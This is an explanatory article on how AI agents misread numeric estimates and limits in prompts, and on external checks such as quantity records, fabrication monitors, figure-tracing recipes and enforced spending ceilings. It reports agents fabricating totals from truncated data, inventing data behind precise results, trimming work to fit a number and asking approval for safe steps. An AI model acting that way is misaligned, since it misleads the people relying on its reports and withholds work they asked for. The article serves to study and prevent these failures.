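Giving a reason for a number can show what the number is for and which direction matters. "Around 800 words, because I'll read it just before a meeting" suggests that 870 words are fine and 2,000 are not. "At most 800 words, because the form cuts off the rest" means that even 801 words are too many. The reason also helps the agent in situations the writer didn't foresee.

Anthropic's general advice is to explain the reason for an instruction. Instead of just banning ellipses, its example prompt explains that speech software will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. In its guide to Claude Fable 5, the company adds that the model tends to do better when the prompt states the intent behind a request. It gives no figures in either place, and neither example concerns a quantity.

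Giving a reason for a hard limit could backfire, because the agent might use the reason to justify ignoring the limit. If the engineer writes "no more than $500, because that's all we have left this month", an agent that expects to finish next month might decide that the limit no longer applies. The engineer can reduce this risk by stating the limit in its own sentence and adding that only he can change it.

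### What to do when the number runs out

An agent that has used its expected 20 calls needs to know what to do next. The instruction "If it takes more than 60 calls, tell me and carry on" makes 60 calls the point at which the agent should report and keep working, rather than stop. This wording is meant to prevent hardening, where the agent treats an estimate as a limit, and the less visible habit of doing less work to stay within the number.

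OpenAI's sample prompts have moved in this direction. The *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, included a prompt with an "absolute maximum of 2 tool calls" and instructions for when the model needed more. The later GPT-5.5 guide has a "retrieval budget" with no number. It tells the model to start with one broad search and search again only under listed conditions, for example if a required fact is missing. Another sample asks for the fewest useful rounds of tool use but puts correctness first. The guide to the GPT-6 models has no advice on tool-call budgets or other numerical limits.

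OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends that a prompt for a short answer state what the answer must keep and what to cut first. The engineer could protect the warnings in his report this way, however the agent interprets the 800.

OpenAI publishes no measurements for these samples. The main risk is that an instruction about what to do past 60 calls is conditional, and Qi and colleagues found that models follow conditional instructions less often than unconditional ones. The agent also has to detect that it has passed 60. A count it has already reached is a better trigger than a forecast of the remaining work, which models underestimate.

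### Must, should and may

Writers often use "must" for rules and "should" for wishes. OpenAI advises reserving words such as "must", "never" and "only" for things that may never vary, such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgement calls, such as when to search again, it recommends a rule for deciding. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use a tool too often if the prompt contains phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool", and suggests a plain "Use this tool when" instead.

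Saving "must" for real limits is sensible, but "should" doesn't reliably mark something as soft. The models that Park and colleagues tested interpreted "should" as an obligation almost as often as "must". An estimate is therefore safer with neither word, as in "I expect about 20 calls". "May" is less risky because the agent can carry on whether it interprets "the job may take 60 calls" as possibility or permission. Park and colleagues didn't test "may", so this advice is also untested.

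### Numbers that a prompt can do without

If the engineer doesn't care how many calls the migration takes, he can delete the estimate from the prompt so that the agent can't misread it or anchor on it. But without the estimate, the agent can't notice that 60 calls is three times what he expected and mention it.

In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut token use by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional. The changes included removing repeated instructions and examples and simplifying tool descriptions, so the gains may have nothing to do with how the prompts worded numbers. OpenAI recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same tests, much as Anthropic did when it looked for the harmful line in Claude Code's prompt. It also advises stating each rule once, because repeating a phrase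 such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe steps it was expected to take.

Numbers in examples are harder to delete. If all three examples in a prompt fetch 10 records, the agent may treat 10 as a rule. Anthropic advises making examples diverse enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns. The examples could instead fetch 3, 25 and 140 records, each with a visible reason for its size. The agent might still treat 3 to 140 as the permitted range, and no one has measured how much the variety helps.

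The *NumPert* experiments show how a set of examples can skew a model's judgement. Besides rewording true claims, Aarnes and Setty made some of them false, for example by changing 1,025 dollars to "about 1200 dollars". They then wrote a prompt with one example of each of six types of alteration, such as a wrong range or a number turned negative. In every example, the altered claim was false. They tested this prompt on Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without reasoning. The table shows the share of claims with "about" that the models judged correctly, before and after adding the examples.

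| Model | False claims with "about" | True claims with "about" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78% → 89% | 74% → 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 89% → 95% | 79% → 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% → 97% | 61% → 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 89% → 92% | 68% → 58% |

The examples helped the models catch false claims, and the gains were larger for some other alterations. Qwen without reasoning went from 43% to 76% on numbers turned negative. But three of the four versions also rejected many more true claims. Every example was false, so they had apparently learned to treat altered-looking numbers in general as false.

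A different prompt, with one ordinary true claim and one ordinary false claim as examples, had the opposite effect on GPT-4o. The model accepted more of the true claims with "about" (77% instead of 69%) but rejected fewer of the false ones (82% instead of 89%). By analogy, a developer who adds examples of agents exceeding an estimate should also add examples of agents stopping at a limit. Otherwise the agent may learn that every number is flexible.

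### Asking when the status is unclear

If the message doesn't show whether a number is a limit, only the user can settle it, but an agent that asks every time would be a nuisance. Under the rule from *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, the agent asks only when no single action suits every reading. Anthropic's sample prompt for Fable 5.1 similarly tells the model to ask only when different readings would lead to materially different work, and first to do everything that doesn't depend on the answer.

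In the migration, the agent should ask before it moves the first record. If the engineer has gone home by call 20, asking then is little better than stopping, because half the records stay on the old server overnight.

Models differ in how readily they ask for clarification. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra asks where earlier models would have made an assumption, so it sometimes stops when the user expected it to continue. OpenAI suggests prompting it to prepare a reviewable result before asking for approval. Fable 5.1 has a similar problem, and Anthropic suggests telling it that nobody is watching and that it shouldn't ask permission for reversible steps the user has already requested. Anthropic warns that this can also make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, so a developer who uses that prompt should label numbers with particular care.

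### Whether caveats weaken real limits

The main objection to this advice is that it may fix one error by causing another. An agent that keeps reading "this isn't a limit" and "go over if you need to" might start to treat the $500 as flexible too. An engineer would usually prefer an agent that stops too early to one that spends his money without permission.

No study described here measured this directly, but the results on hidden constraints and altered claims make the objection plausible. In both cases, a prompt that improved one kind of answer made the opposite kind worse. A general caveat such as "treat the numbers in this message as rough guides" seems especially risky, because it also applies to the $500.

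Goel and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. Their prompt warned the model that some constraints might be soft, and the model still rarely treated a hard one as soft. But they didn't compare this with a prompt that lacked the warning, and their count of these errors left out budgets.

Two of Anthropic's sample prompts are meant to stop Claude from quitting because its context window is filling up, but their caveats differ in scope. The one in the general guide tells Claude to finish tasks "even if the end of your budget is approaching". An agent that also has a real token budget could easily apply this to that budget instead. The one in the Fable 5 guide tells the model not to stop "on account of context limits", which doesn't cover a spending limit. Naming the specific number in each caveat is probably the best protection that wording can offer.

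### The engineer's message, rewritten

With these techniques, the four sentences from the start could become:

> I estimate the migration will take about 20 tool calls. This is not a limit, so finish the job even if it takes more. If it takes more than 60, say so in the report. Spend no more than $500 in total. Before you move any records, check that the whole job fits within that budget. If it doesn't, ask me first. I'd like the report to be around 800 words, because I have to read it just before a meeting. Keep every warning, even if that makes it longer. The API accepts at most 100 requests a minute from our whole account. Stay within that limit across all machines, but you don't need to reach it.

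In the first line, "I estimate" replaces "should", and the caveat covers only the tool calls. The 60 is the point at which an overrun is worth reporting.

The revised prompt keeps "no more than $500" because that wording was already clear. The additions concern timing, because an agent that discovers the problem only at the last payment obeys the limit but still leaves the engineer with half a database on each server.

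The report line now includes a reason, so the agent can tell that a slightly long report is fine. It also specifies the one thing the agent may not cut.

The last line makes clear that the limit covers all machines together, so an agent that runs five machines won't let each of them send 100 requests. "At most" makes clear that the number is a maximum, and the final sentence guards against treating it as a quota to fill.

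The new message is more than four times as long as the old one. That is too long for a small job, where the engineer could drop the first line and keep the three numbers he cares about. The extra minute of typing seems worthwhile if the job runs overnight.

### A test with three labels

Anyone who can run an agent several dozen times can check whether these labels work. The test gives the agent the same task with the same figure, labelled as an estimate, a preference or a limit. The task should be harmless and have a clear list of required results, such as checking records in a copy of the database. The tester first runs it without any number to see how many calls it normally takes. Suppose that is 30. The next step is to add one of these sentences, with 10, 20 or 60 in place of N:

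- Estimate: "I estimate that this will take about N tool calls."
- Preference: "I'd prefer you to use no more than N tool calls, but finish the job."
- Limit: "Use no more than N tool calls, even if the job is unfinished."

That makes nine versions. An agent that reads the labels correctly would behave like this:

| Label | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Finishes at about 30 and may mention the overrun | Finishes at about 30 | Finishes at about 30 without extras |
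| Preference | Finishes, skipping optional checks | Finishes, skipping optional checks | Finishes at about 30 without extras |
| Limit | Stops by 10 and reports what is missing | Stops by 20 and reports what is missing | Finishes at about 30 without extras |

The test needs two scores, both taken from the runs with 10 and 20:

- over-compliance = runs with missing results ÷ all runs labelled as an estimate or a preference
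- breaches = runs with more than N calls ÷ all runs labelled as a limit

A change to the prompt is a clear improvement only if it lowers the over-compliance score or the breach score without raising the other. Both scores are needed because an agent can score perfectly on over-compliance by ignoring every number, or on breaches by treating every number as a ceiling. The runs with 60 show whether the agent pads its work to reach that number.

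The tester should count calls in the harness's log, since the agent's own count may be wrong, and switch off any enforced limit during the test. The runs without a number are a baseline. If the agent often leaves those unfinished, it has a problem that no label will fix. Ten runs of each version make 90 in all, enough to reveal a large effect but not a small one. If a new wording cut over-compliance with the estimate label from 6 runs in 20 to 1 in 20, the drop could still be chance.

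The results apply to one model, one task and one harness. Anthropic gives the same warning about techniques listed in its guide for a particular model, and recommends testing them before using them on another model.

The table below summarises the evidence for each technique. None of the figures measures how often an agent misreads a quantity. "Practice alone" means the advice is based on providers' or developers' experience, not a published measurement.

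| Technique | Error targeted | Evidence and measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Label the number's status | Hardening, softening | Indirect. Stating a hidden constraint raised accuracy from 83% to 93% (Li and colleagues) |
| Give a range | Approximate amount read as exact | Indirect and unfavourable. GPT-4o accepted 55% of true claims with a range and 69% with "about" (Aarnes and Setty) |
| Give the reason | Hardening, wrong direction | Practice alone |
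| Say what to do beyond the number | Hardening, trimmed work | Practice alone. GPT-4o followed 35% of conditional constraints and 58% of unconditional ones (Qi and colleagues) |
| Keep "must" for real limits | Hardening | Indirect. Models saw an obligation in 86% of sentences with "must" and 79% with "should" (Park and colleagues) |
| Remove numbers that do no work | Hardening, anchoring | Indirect. Leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% (OpenAI) |
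| Vary the values in examples | Example taken as a rule | Practice alone. One-sided examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on false claims with "about" by 11 points and cut it on true ones by 15 (Aarnes and Setty) |
| Have the model restate numbers and their status | Hardening, softening | Untested in this form. Listing preconditions added 4 points where a constraint applied and cost 42 where it didn't (Li and colleagues) |
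| Ask the user | Unclear status | Practice alone |

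## Checks outside the prompt

An agent can read every label in a prompt correctly and still exceed a spending limit, so the prompt's wording can't guarantee that the limit holds. Software outside the model can decline a payment that is over the limit, redo a calculation, or confirm that a figure came from a real file. It is much worse at telling whether the engineer meant a number as a limit, so that check needs a second model or a person.

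### A record for each quantity

These checks are easier if the agent first records how it understood each number. A simple record has five fields: the value, the unit, the bound, the status and the phrase the number came from. The table shows a correct record for "The migration should take about 20 tool calls" and a faulty one that turns the estimate into a limit.

| Field | Correct record | Faulty record | What code can check |
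|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 20 | It is a number and occurs in the source phrase |
| Unit | tool calls | tool calls | It is on a list of known units |
| Bound | approximate | maximum | It is one of the permitted words |
| Status | estimate | limit | It is one of the permitted words |
| Source phrase | "should take about 20 tool calls" | "should take about 20 tool calls" | It occurs word for word in the message |

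A schema defines the fields a record must have and the values each may take. Software can use it to reject a record that has no unit or has a status that isn't on the list. A few more lines of code can check that the source phrase appears in the message. The faulty record passes all of these checks because "maximum" and "limit" are permitted values and the phrase does appear in the message.

Finding the error requires comparing the status with the phrase. Code can do this crudely by flagging any limit whose source phrase contains "about", "expect" or "estimate". That would catch the faulty record, but it would miss "the migration should take 20 tool calls" and wrongly flag "spend no more than about $500". A second model can compare the meanings, though it may make the same mistake as the first. The engineer is the best judge, and he can spot the error fastest if the software shows him what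 the record would make the agent do, such as "The agent will stop after 20 tool calls, even if the migration is unfinished."

This comparison matters more when a system writes its own rules. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives simple rules from a task and repeats any step whose output breaks one. The study didn't test estimates, but if the system derived "use no more than 20 tool calls" from the engineer's message, it might reject correct work from the twenty-first call on. Its checks can't guarantee that a real limit is enforced either, because after a set number of failed attempts RunAgent accepts a plain answer from the model so that the plan can finish.

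### Rules that users mark themselves

Another option is to let users specify whether each requirement is hard or soft. In U-Define, a planning system by Lee and colleagues, users write each requirement in ordinary language and mark its type.

For a hard rule, a language model translates the rule into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, such as "the permit comes before the work". The system translates the result back into English so the user can keep or delete it. Another language model translates the finished plan, and a program called a model checker tests whether any sequence of events allowed by the plan breaks the rule. For soft rules, a model rates the plan from one to five stars and explains the rating.

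Lee and colleagues tested the system with 12 people, who each planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. Everyone used four versions in random order: one with both kinds of rule, one with only hard rules, one with only soft rules and one with neither. The table compares the full version with the others. A p-value below 0.05 means that a difference this large would be unlikely if the two versions were equally good.

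| Full version compared with | Usefulness | Satisfaction | Rounds of fixing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of rule | Higher (p = 0.0003) | Higher (p = 0.0052) | Fewer (p < 0.0001) |
| Hard rules only | Higher (p = 0.0074) | Higher (p = 0.0413) | More (p = 0.0008) |
| Soft rules only | No significant difference | No significant difference | Fewer (p = 0.0176) |

The study is reasonable evidence that people can sort their own requirements and like doing so, but weaker evidence that the checks work, because the participants rated the plans and nobody counted how many met the rules. Six participants were frustrated when the system misinterpreted a hard rule or missed a violation.

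The translation into logic is one weak point, because even an exact model checker will check the wrong rule if the translation is wrong. One rule required that the cook receive a snack during the cooking. The translation required only that the cook receive one at some point, so a plan with a snack after the meal would have passed.

Six professionals, including an accountant and a construction superintendent, then used the system for their own work. They relied mostly on hard rules, many of them about amounts, such as "stay within a $3500 budget". U-Define's logic deals with the order of events and can't add up costs. A few lines of ordinary code would be simpler and more reliable for checking a budget.

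### Comparing the request, the formula and the code

A model can misread a request when turning it into a mathematical program and still get the correct final result. Li and colleagues, who compiled the OptArgus list of modelling errors, checked the programs that 13 models wrote for 484 problems. Of the programs that gave the right optimal value, between 1.0% and 31.1% contained a structural error, depending on the model. The highest rate came from a small model fine-tuned for this work, and the next highest was 24.5%.

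A program that weakens "use exactly two trucks" to "use at most two" still returns the right cost as long as two trucks are the cheapest choice. When the orders change and one truck becomes cheaper, the program uses one and breaks the rule.

The paper's detector, also called OptArgus, compares the request, the formula and the code. A coordinating model first sorts the request into quantities, units, hard requirements, soft preferences and a few other categories. This resembles a set of quantity records, but it has no category for estimates. The coordinator then calls up to four specialist models, one each for the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code. Fixed rules remove duplicate findings and rank the rest.

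Li and colleagues compared this with a single model that had the same material and list of errors but did everything in one pass.

| Test | OptArgus | Single auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 484 correct cases: reported no error | 85.3% | 48.3% |
| 1,266 cases with one planted error: named the right family first | 76.7% | 72.3% |
| The same 1,266 cases: named the exact type first | 40.3% | 33.9% |
| 6,292 real model outputs: F1 for detecting an error | 0.617 | 0.521 |

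F1 combines missed errors and false alarms in one score. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of faulty outputs the detector flags, FP is the number of correct outputs it flags, and FN is the number of faulty outputs it misses. About a third of the real outputs were faulty, so a detector that flagged every output would score 0.50. The single auditor scored only a little higher, and OptArgus scored clearly higher but is still far from reliable.

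OptArgus's advantage also depends on the underlying model. The main results use DeepSeek-V3.2. With Qwen3-Max-Preview, OptArgus reported no errors in 72.7% of correct cases, compared with 60.3% for the single auditor, and the two named the exact error about equally often. The researchers could plant only 58 of their 83 error types, and they give no separate score for preferences turned into hard constraints, so it is unclear how often OptArgus would detect that a model had turned "balanced as far as possible" into a = b.

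### Partial data that looks complete

Agents can also report a wrong total because a tool gave them only part of the data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made the tools fail in nine ways. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them correctly but reported the result, $32,000, as the total revenue "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

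Of 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended with the agent stating a wrong or unsupported value as fact. With truncated data, the share was 38.3%. Telling the agents to report missing data and never invent a value lowered the overall share to 13.7%, but the share with truncated data was still 40%, since an agent has no reason to report a gap it hasn't noticed.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, a stronger model that watches the agent once an error has appeared and can send it corrections. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor also runs up to four checks:

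1. Code looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' output and objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no figure to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved.
4. A model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

The table shows the results with all four checks and with only the first three, which don't need a model's judgement.

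| Outcome | No monitor | All four checks | First three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all faults | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabricated, all faults | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Fabricated, truncated data | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The monitor helped overall but did little about errors like the $32,000 total. Truncated data produces no error message, so in 224 of 324 such runs the monitor never stepped in. Recalculating doesn't help either, because the rows the agent received do add up to $32,000.

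A model that checks an answer against a tool's output can't see what the output leaves out, so the tool has to supply that information. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive. One of its search tools returned at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on misleading outputs like this one and had three models check each answer against the output. The models accepted the false answers all 90 times. When the output included its limits, for example "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents", they rejected the false answers all 90 times.

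A draft of one tool guessed a page number from a word's position in the text but didn't label it as a guess, and agents reported it as the exact page. When the tool did label the guess, agents still overstated their certainty in 20% of answers, partly because the tool didn't label a second number that it had calculated from the first. The fact that a number is an estimate can therefore be lost when a tool reports it as well as when an agent reads it, and every figure derived from an estimate needs its own label.

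Jeffries' improved outputs included instructions as well as facts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels alone changed what agents wrote. The labels did little to prevent errors with identification numbers. When a user asked for the number of a scanned page and the improved output didn't contain one, 94% of the agents' answers still made an unsupported claim. Agents gave the document's number even though the output labelled it as a document number. In some cases they instead gave an identifier from a link to the archive.

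### Tracing figures to their source

A source check establishes where a figure came from. Suppose the migration report states that 9,970 records moved successfully. Searching the logs for "9,970" is a start, but *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), which traces whether agents computed and saw the values they needed, notes that a match by number can land on a line about a different quantity.

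Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, avoid the search by having the agent state its source. For each number it writes in a research paper, the agent also writes a recipe, a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. Software reruns the recipe after each edit. The recipe's unrounded result r has to round to the printed number v at its d decimal places:

|r − v| ≤ ½ · 10⁻ᵈ

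If the paper gives an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe returns 81.8421%, the difference is far more than the permitted 0.05, and the software flags the number for the agent to check. The recipe must not contain the printed number, and it must use data files that existed before the session began and haven't changed since.

The rule about files matters because an agent can calculate correctly from invented data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of published studies but couldn't read one study's tables. It filled in averages based on assumptions and then reported precise effect sizes. Rerunning the calculation wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it would have given the same effect sizes. Under the file rule, an agent couldn't use a data file it had just made up.

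Nguyen and Bagci tested the check on 24 papers with 138 planted errors. When they offered the check only as a tool, their main writing agent left as many errors as it did with no check. When the software ran the check automatically, it removed every planted error for all three sizes of writing model. An instruction such as "verify your figures before you finish" may therefore do little if the agent decides whether to follow it.

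The check can't verify that a recipe calculates what the sentence means. A recipe that counts 14 data series passes even if the sentence is about the 12 distinct ones. Similarly, code that counts rows in the new database could confirm the 9,970 even if some rows are duplicates.

### Checking units

Code can prevent many unit errors if it stores the unit with the value. When the record contains "30 seconds" and a setting takes milliseconds, the harness can convert 30 to 30,000 without involving the model. It can also block attempts to add dollars to euros. If the agent wrongly records 30 milliseconds, code can catch the error by comparing the record with the source phrase, which says "seconds". This check is easier than checking a status because the unit usually appears in the phrase. It doesn't work if the source doesn't state a unit, as on some pages in Nandula's financial reports.

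"Percent" and "percentage points" are both plain ratios, so a check that looks only at physical dimensions would treat a rise of 2% and a rise of 2 percentage points as the same. The record should therefore distinguish them. A unit check would also miss cases where people mean different things by the same unit. One of the professionals who tested U-Define wrote "one year" and meant a nine-month academic year, but the system planned for twelve months.

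### Enforced ceilings

Once someone has confirmed that $500 is a limit, the harness should enforce it. Before each payment, code can apply a simple rule:

approve only if spent + reserved + price ≤ 500

"Reserved" covers payments the harness has approved but that haven't gone through yet. If the agent has spent $470, has $20 reserved and asks to pay $25, the total would be $515, so the code declines. Without the reserved amount, two machines could each request a $25 payment at the same moment, and both would pass.

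The ceiling also has to cover every way of spending money. For the migration, the safest place for the $500 limit is the payment account, since a cap in one purchasing tool won't stop an agent that rents a server through another. Likewise, the limit of 100 requests a minute needs a counter shared by all the machines, which can delay a request instead of refusing it. Similarly, PaperAnchor's optional mode for blocking faulty edits also undoes changes that the agent makes through a shell command instead of the editing tool. PaperAnchor also keeps its records outside the agent's working folder, so that the agent can't change them by accident.

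When an agent hits a limit, the tool should return a clear message about it. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, the same tool failed at the same point but returned either misleading partial data or a plain message that the data was unavailable. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with the partial data and 16.0% with the plain message. A message about a declined payment should therefore include the limit, the amount spent and the person to ask. If the tool instead bought a smaller server to stay under $500 without reporting the change, that could lead the agent to report that everything went as planned.

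An enforced ceiling also makes it safer to tell the agent that estimates are flexible. The engineer can write "about 20 tool calls, but go over if you need to" with less worry that the agent will treat the $500 limit as flexible too, because a payment over that limit will fail.

The 20 shouldn't be a limit in the harness. To guard against an agent that repeats the same failing command all night, the engineer could have the harness pause the job and notify him after, say, 300 calls. Because that limit is meant to catch a fault, it should be far above any plausible size of the job.

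A cap doesn't prevent a half-finished migration, so the agent should still check the full cost before it starts, as the rewritten message asks.

### False alarms and costs

OptArgus raised a false alarm on 14.7% of correct cases. At that rate, a company checking 100 programs, 5 of them faulty, would get about 14 false alarms. Even if OptArgus caught all 5 faulty programs, nearly three in four alarms would be wrong. The single auditor would raise about 49 false alarms on the same programs, and people would probably soon stop reading its alarms.

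Model judges are especially prone to this when they can't verify what they are judging. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor used a model to judge whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones. Even the final version lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's share of correct answers by 5.7 percentage points, while cutting its fabricated answers by 6.9 points. Code can raise false alarms too. The monitor's recalculation sometimes misidentified the kind of total a task needed and rejected a correct answer.

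The price of a check varies widely:

| Check | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| PaperAnchor's rerun of its recipes | Under a second for most papers, with no model call |
| OptArgus | About 6 model calls, 48,000 tokens and a minute per case |
| Kaynar and colleagues' monitor | 6.4 extra model calls per run, for agents that took about 11 steps |
| U-Define's model checker | About three minutes per check |

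PaperAnchor's figure doesn't include the work of writing a recipe for every number. The long wait for each check was also part of the reason that participants with only hard rules in U-Define revised their plans less.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Kaynar and colleagues let the agent revise its answer once after an objection, so a correct answer can survive a mistaken objection. Nguyen and Bagci found that blocking a faulty edit worked no better than reporting it and letting the agent fix it. A warning is therefore usually enough for a figure in a report. But the code should block a payment it flags and let the engineer overrule the block, because he may not get the money back.

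Checks on status are the hardest to automate, but a typical message contains few numbers, so a person can do them. The engineer's message has four numbers, and before the agent moves the first record, he could spend well under a minute reading four sentences about what it will do with them.
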